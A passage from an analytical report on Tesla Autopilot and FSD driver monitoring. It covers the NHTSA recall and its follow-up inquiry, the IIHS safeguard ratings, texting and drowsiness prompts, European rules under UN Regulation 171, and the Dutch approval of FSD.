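| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
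| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

The suspension was the clearest penalty for drivers who kept ignoring warnings, and Tesla still uses a version of it. The second change, however, still let drivers use basic Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla says the feature is meant for controlled-access highways, which drivers enter and exit by ramps. The company could have blocked it on other roads, but instead required more of drivers who used it there.

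### NHTSA's doubts about the remedy

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened another, RQ24009, to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. The new investigation covers Autopilot but not FSD, so it won't determine whether Tesla's newer camera-based monitoring of FSD drivers is adequate.

NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, all of the three types on which it had based its case for the recall. In nine, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of grip, and five happened after the driver accidentally overrode Autosteer.

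Twenty crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem. Judging whether it helped requires knowing how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on, and how often similar cars without the update crashed over the same distance. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage for both groups. The comparison could still mislead, because Tesla updated newer cars with cameras first, so for a time the cars without the update were disproportionately older.

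Tesla left the single-pull option off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update. Owners had to find it in a menu and could switch it off again just as easily, which NHTSA's testers were able to do while driving. The drivers who most need the option are those who don't know about accidental overrides, and they have little reason to look for it.

NHTSA also tested when the warnings began. Staff at its vehicle test center obscured the cabin camera in an updated car and could not identify a difference from the car's behavior before the update. So a driver who covered the camera would apparently get the first reminder no sooner than before the recall. The same may be true of older cars that have no camera, although NHTSA didn't report testing one. The result was preliminary, and it doesn't show how much the update helped when the camera had a clear view, or whether the threat of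 suspension changed drivers' behavior.

Tesla had also altered the remedy after releasing it, changing the sensitivity of the extra monitoring just after activation and the period of driving over which the software judged attention. NHTSA did not disclose whether these changes made the check stricter or more lenient. Tesla can revise a software remedy with any later update, whereas a physical part replaced in a recall stays in the car.

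NHTSA asked about two other updates, one to reduce crashes caused by skidding on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed crashes in lanes that become turn-only. It had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had fixed them separately from it.

Much of the letter concerned human factors, the study of how people use machines. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had tested each change on human participants, whether it had predicted how many crashes each would prevent, and how many employees worked on human factors. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told the Associated Press that a company whose technology depends on human interaction needs someone who understands that field (Fortune, 2024).

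Tesla's answers were due by July 1, 2024. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA appears not to have published a decision to close it or seek a further recall.

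## How strictly should drivers be supervised?

NHTSA concluded before the 2023 recall that Autopilot's attention checks were too weak, but it didn't specify how strong they should be. IIHS proposed an answer in March 2024, when it published criteria for Level 2 systems and rated 14 of them. Tesla has since gone the other way, giving FSD drivers fewer reminders.

### The case for stricter checks

IIHS wants cars to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road with both hands full. For IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), engineers recorded how each car reacted when the driver looked down, let go of the wheel or was hidden from the camera. For hands-free systems, the test driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone.

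Under the criteria, the car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away from the road or no longer having hands ready to steer. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of alert or begin an emergency slowdown. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car should be slowing by 35 seconds. It should also send a call for help and prevent the driver from restarting the automation for the rest of the drive.

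Carmakers could already meet the alert deadlines in 2024. The Teammate system in the Lexus LS sounded and displayed its alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. In the month-long study of 14 drivers, Autopilot could stay silent for about 15 seconds.

IIHS also wants drivers to be able to steer within the lane without switching the system off. A driver who has to reactivate the system after every small correction may stop making corrections. Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat, including one in which a pickup with a trailer weaved in the next lane. Owners whose systems allow steering were 48% less likely to say they would pass the pickup hands-free than owners whose systems switch off when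 the driver steers.

The tolerant systems were Ford's and Nissan's, and the others were General Motors' and Tesla's. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the survey measured what people said they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways.

### How Tesla scored

IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. The table compares the Tesla systems' category scores in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* with those of the best-rated system and one of Ford's.

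| Category | Lexus Teammate | Ford BlueCruise | Tesla Autopilot | Tesla FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Marginal | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |
| Attention reminders | Good | Good | Poor | Acceptable |
| Emergency procedures | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Driver starts or confirms lane changes | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Limits on restarting after a stop | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Poor |
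| Driver can share the steering | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Seat belt and other safety features required | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Overall | Acceptable | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The overall rating covers more than how well a car detects distraction. Ford's system beat the Lexus on driver monitoring but was rated poor overall, with a poor score for the safety features it required. FSD lost marks for changing lanes without the driver's input, which Tesla sells as one of its features. The ratings don't include crash rates, so they can't show how many crashes a better score would prevent.

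Carmakers disagreed with some of the criteria. BMW said its tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the driver-monitoring camera in a system that requires hands on the wheel (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*). But a wheel sensor can't detect a phone in the driver's other hand.

IIHS tested both Tesla systems on software version 2023.7.10, which predates the December 2023 recall and FSD's switch to camera-based monitoring. According to Claims Journal, Harkey said at the time that IIHS would test the updated Autopilot, but in January 2026 IIHS still listed the same 14 systems and appears not to have published newer ratings. The poor ratings are therefore good evidence about Tesla's old safeguards but weak evidence about FSD today.

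### Tesla's case for fewer reminders

Musk has argued that FSD is becoming good enough for Tesla to relax its checks on drivers. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, he called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road". He said Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and expected to allow texting within a month or two, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*. He also called texting "kind of the killer" application because people want to do it in the car. Musk has a financial interest in FSD's popularity, since his pay package depends partly on Tesla reaching 10 million active FSD subscriptions.

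The complaint about reminders has some merit. In the month-long Autopilot study, about half of the silent reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and the reminders drew drivers' eyes to the touchscreen. An attentive driver who gets many needless warnings may also start to ignore the useful ones.

Strict checks could do harm if they lead drivers to switch FSD off before picking up a phone. Suppose that texting while steering by hand is five times as dangerous per minute as texting under FSD. A stricter check that prevents 100 minutes of texting under FSD would then increase the overall danger if drivers moved more than 20 of those minutes to manual driving. The real difference in danger and the amount of switching are unknown, so this is a reason to measure both rather than to relax the checks now. Tesla could also use its existing driver-facing camera to warn about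 phones when FSD is off.

Complacency is a problem for the claim that reminders matter less as FSD improves, because drivers tend to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Fewer reminders are safe only if the gain in reliability outweighs the loss of attention, and Tesla's published statistics are a poor guide to whether it does.

Tesla executives have said that cars using FSD are ten times safer than human-driven cars, and Musk has shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized these figures in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation. According to the letter, from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Tesla:

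- counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones
- compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features
- counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds
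- relied on automatic reports, which a severe crash can prevent the car from sending.

The first two choices make FSD look better than a like-for-like comparison would. The five-second window could too, because if a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash to correct its mistake, the crash isn't counted. A 30-second window could make FSD look worse, because it can include crashes that the driver caused after taking over. The senators didn't calculate what FSD's advantage would be after correcting for these problems, so their letter doesn't show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving.

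Even a fair comparison wouldn't settle the dispute over reminders. Tesla's crash figures come from cars whose drivers were subject to its attention checks, so they reflect the combined performance of FSD and a supervised driver. Mueller made this point about texting, telling Rogelberg that if drivers stop supervising, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore".

### Texting in traffic

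In December 2025 an X user asked Musk whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Tesla's manual still banned handheld devices, and texting at the wheel was illegal in every US state except Montana, according to federal statistics that Rogelberg cited.

Musk may have meant only that the car would issue fewer warnings. Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive* inferred that Tesla was relaxing the checks in stop-and-go traffic or at red lights. Relaxing them there would be least dangerous, because a mistake at low speed is less likely to kill anyone. But Musk gave no speed or traffic limit, and a driver could take his answer as permission to text on a highway.

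Electrek objected mainly that, under Level 2, the driver bears the legal risk of following Musk's advice. It argued that if Tesla believes a driver can safely text in some conditions, the company could classify FSD as Level 3 in those conditions and accept liability for the driving.

### Telling drowsy drivers to use FSD

In 2025, Tesla's software update 2025.32.3 reportedly began showing some drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Another message suggested FSD to drivers who drifted in their lane. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from the Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, cites WIRED's report of the wording.

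Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected in an email to Tesla that the feature could promote FSD to drowsy or impaired drivers, encourage them to rely on it too much, and imply that it could operate without continuous supervision. She asked Tesla to reconcile the prompt with its manuals, which at the time told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. She also cited August 2025 public statements by Tesla and its representatives that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that the trend was toward fewer nags. Topka asked for an answer by September 30, and none appears to be public.

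The prompt has a plausible safety rationale. Someone who is nodding off while steering by hand may leave the road within seconds, and FSD would probably keep the car in its lane. If a drowsy driver's only choice were whether to use FSD, using it might well be safer. But the driver can also stop and rest, and a message that offers FSD as the remedy makes that less likely. It also encourages the driver to supervise FSD just after the car has detected signs that they are unfit to do so. Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, accepted that suggesting driver assistance to an alert person after a brief lane drift is different.

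### Videos of apparently sleeping drivers

In 2026 NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system is on, and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". Some drivers told NBC they had evaded the cabin camera.

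A count of videos can't show how often Tesla drivers fall asleep. People post striking clips, some drivers may be pretending, and a sleeping driver whom nobody films isn't counted. The 17 videos in 2026 don't prove that sleeping has become more common, because more people may be using FSD or posting clips. Calculating a rate would require the miles driven, and comparing it with other cars would require a matching count for them. People fall asleep in ordinary cars too, but those cars usually leave the road before anyone can film the driver.

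A single authentic video can still be informative if it is long enough. A clip of a driver with closed eyes for a few seconds might end just before an alarm, but several minutes of footage of a driver asleep at highway speed would show that the monitoring had failed in that car.

In September 2026, Krishnamoorthi wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about the videos. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's camera-based monitoring, what data it had on inattention in crashes, and what findings would lead it to declare the monitoring a safety defect. Tesla, NHTSA and the Transportation Department did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Krishnamoorthi wanted a written reply by September 30, but no reply appears to be public.

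### What Europe requires

UN Regulation 171 sets rules for Level 2 systems in the European Union and other places that apply it. Its original text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires these systems to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road. The table adds up the regulation's separate time limits, which apply above 10 km/h (about 6 mph), and compares the totals with the IIHS criteria.

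| Latest time for each step | IIHS, eyes or hands | UN rule, eyes off the road | UN rule, hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 10 seconds, two kinds | 5 seconds, normally two kinds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the eyes are on the road; may be visual only |
| Stronger alert | 20 seconds, third kind or slowdown | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds, with sound or vibration |
| Instruction to take over | Not specified | 13 seconds | Not specified |
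| Start of an emergency stop or slowdown | 35 seconds | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

The UN rule is much stricter than IIHS about drivers looking away from the road. It lets drivers keep their hands off the wheel for longer than they can look away. This makes sense if the main danger is a driver who hasn't seen the hazard, because moving a hand to the wheel takes less time than working out what is happening on the road.

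Five seconds is still a long time to look away, given that researchers associate glances of more than two seconds with a higher crash risk. The regulation also lets a carmaker treat a driver as attentive again after as little as 200 milliseconds of looking at the road, if that is enough for the situation. A driver could exploit this with quick glances up from a phone, so carmakers must also deal with repeated short lapses, though they can choose how.

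Later amendments loosened the rule about hands. One adopted set lets systems skip asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024), and it took effect on September 26, 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would also cover hands-off driving away from highways and strengthen the monitoring of disengaged drivers.

### The Dutch approval of FSD

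The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on April 10, 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the approval was under Regulation 171, and Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, described it as provisional, under a procedure for new technology. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. According to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, sensors check that drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are available, and drivers who stay inattentive temporarily lose access to the system. Popa reported that drivers must also pass a tutorial and a quiz before using it.

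RDW tested the system for more than 18 months and now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June 2026, reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

That is only about 600 kilometers per car, so drivers had barely had time to become complacent. RDW also didn't say what it counted as a relevant incident. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the MIT study, no incidents in 24 million kilometers is consistent with a true rate as high as one per 8 million kilometers.

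RDW's wording also became more cautious. In April it said that strict monitoring made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it said FSD was "at least as safe". Outsiders can't check either statement, because the safety file is confidential at Tesla's request. The European Transport Safety Council sent RDW questions within a week of the approval, according to its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

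By September 12, 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch approval, according to Popa. These decisions add little independent evidence, since the five countries did no testing of their own. RDW also warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, so the Dutch results can't show how well the monitoring works in American cars.

### What US law requires

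The US appears to have no federal standard that requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver or sets deadlines for its alerts. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road. In 2024 IIHS described its ratings as an attempt to fill a "regulatory void" left by NHTSA's inaction, and Harkey called on the agency to do more to set standards, Krisher reported.

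NHTSA can still treat weak monitoring as a safety defect, as it did before the 2023 recall, but it must build each case from evidence about cars already in use. For Autopilot, that took more than two years. Software updates let Tesla fix needless warnings quickly, but they also let it test a looser limit on public roads before anyone outside the company has seen evidence that the limit is safe.

### Can monitoring make a passive driver a reliable backup?

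Bainbridge's argument that people are bad at watching for rare faults can lead to a more radical conclusion than IIHS draws. On this view, no monitoring system can make a passive human a dependable backup, because drivers can look at the road without understanding what is happening in time to act.

One argument for stricter supervision is that drivers can be a useful backup even if they aren't dependable. If FSD made one serious mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers caught 90% of these mistakes, one would go uncorrected every 100,000 miles. Stricter checks that raised the share to 95% would halve the number of uncorrected mistakes, even though drivers would still miss one in 20.

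This calculation is too optimistic if the system and the driver tend to fail together. Fog or low sun can blind a camera and a person at the same time. NHTSA is investigating whether the FSD software in about 3.2 million Teslas detects poor visibility and warns drivers early enough for them to respond. A driver who is warned too late may crash even while watching the road. The investigation covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to the Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi.
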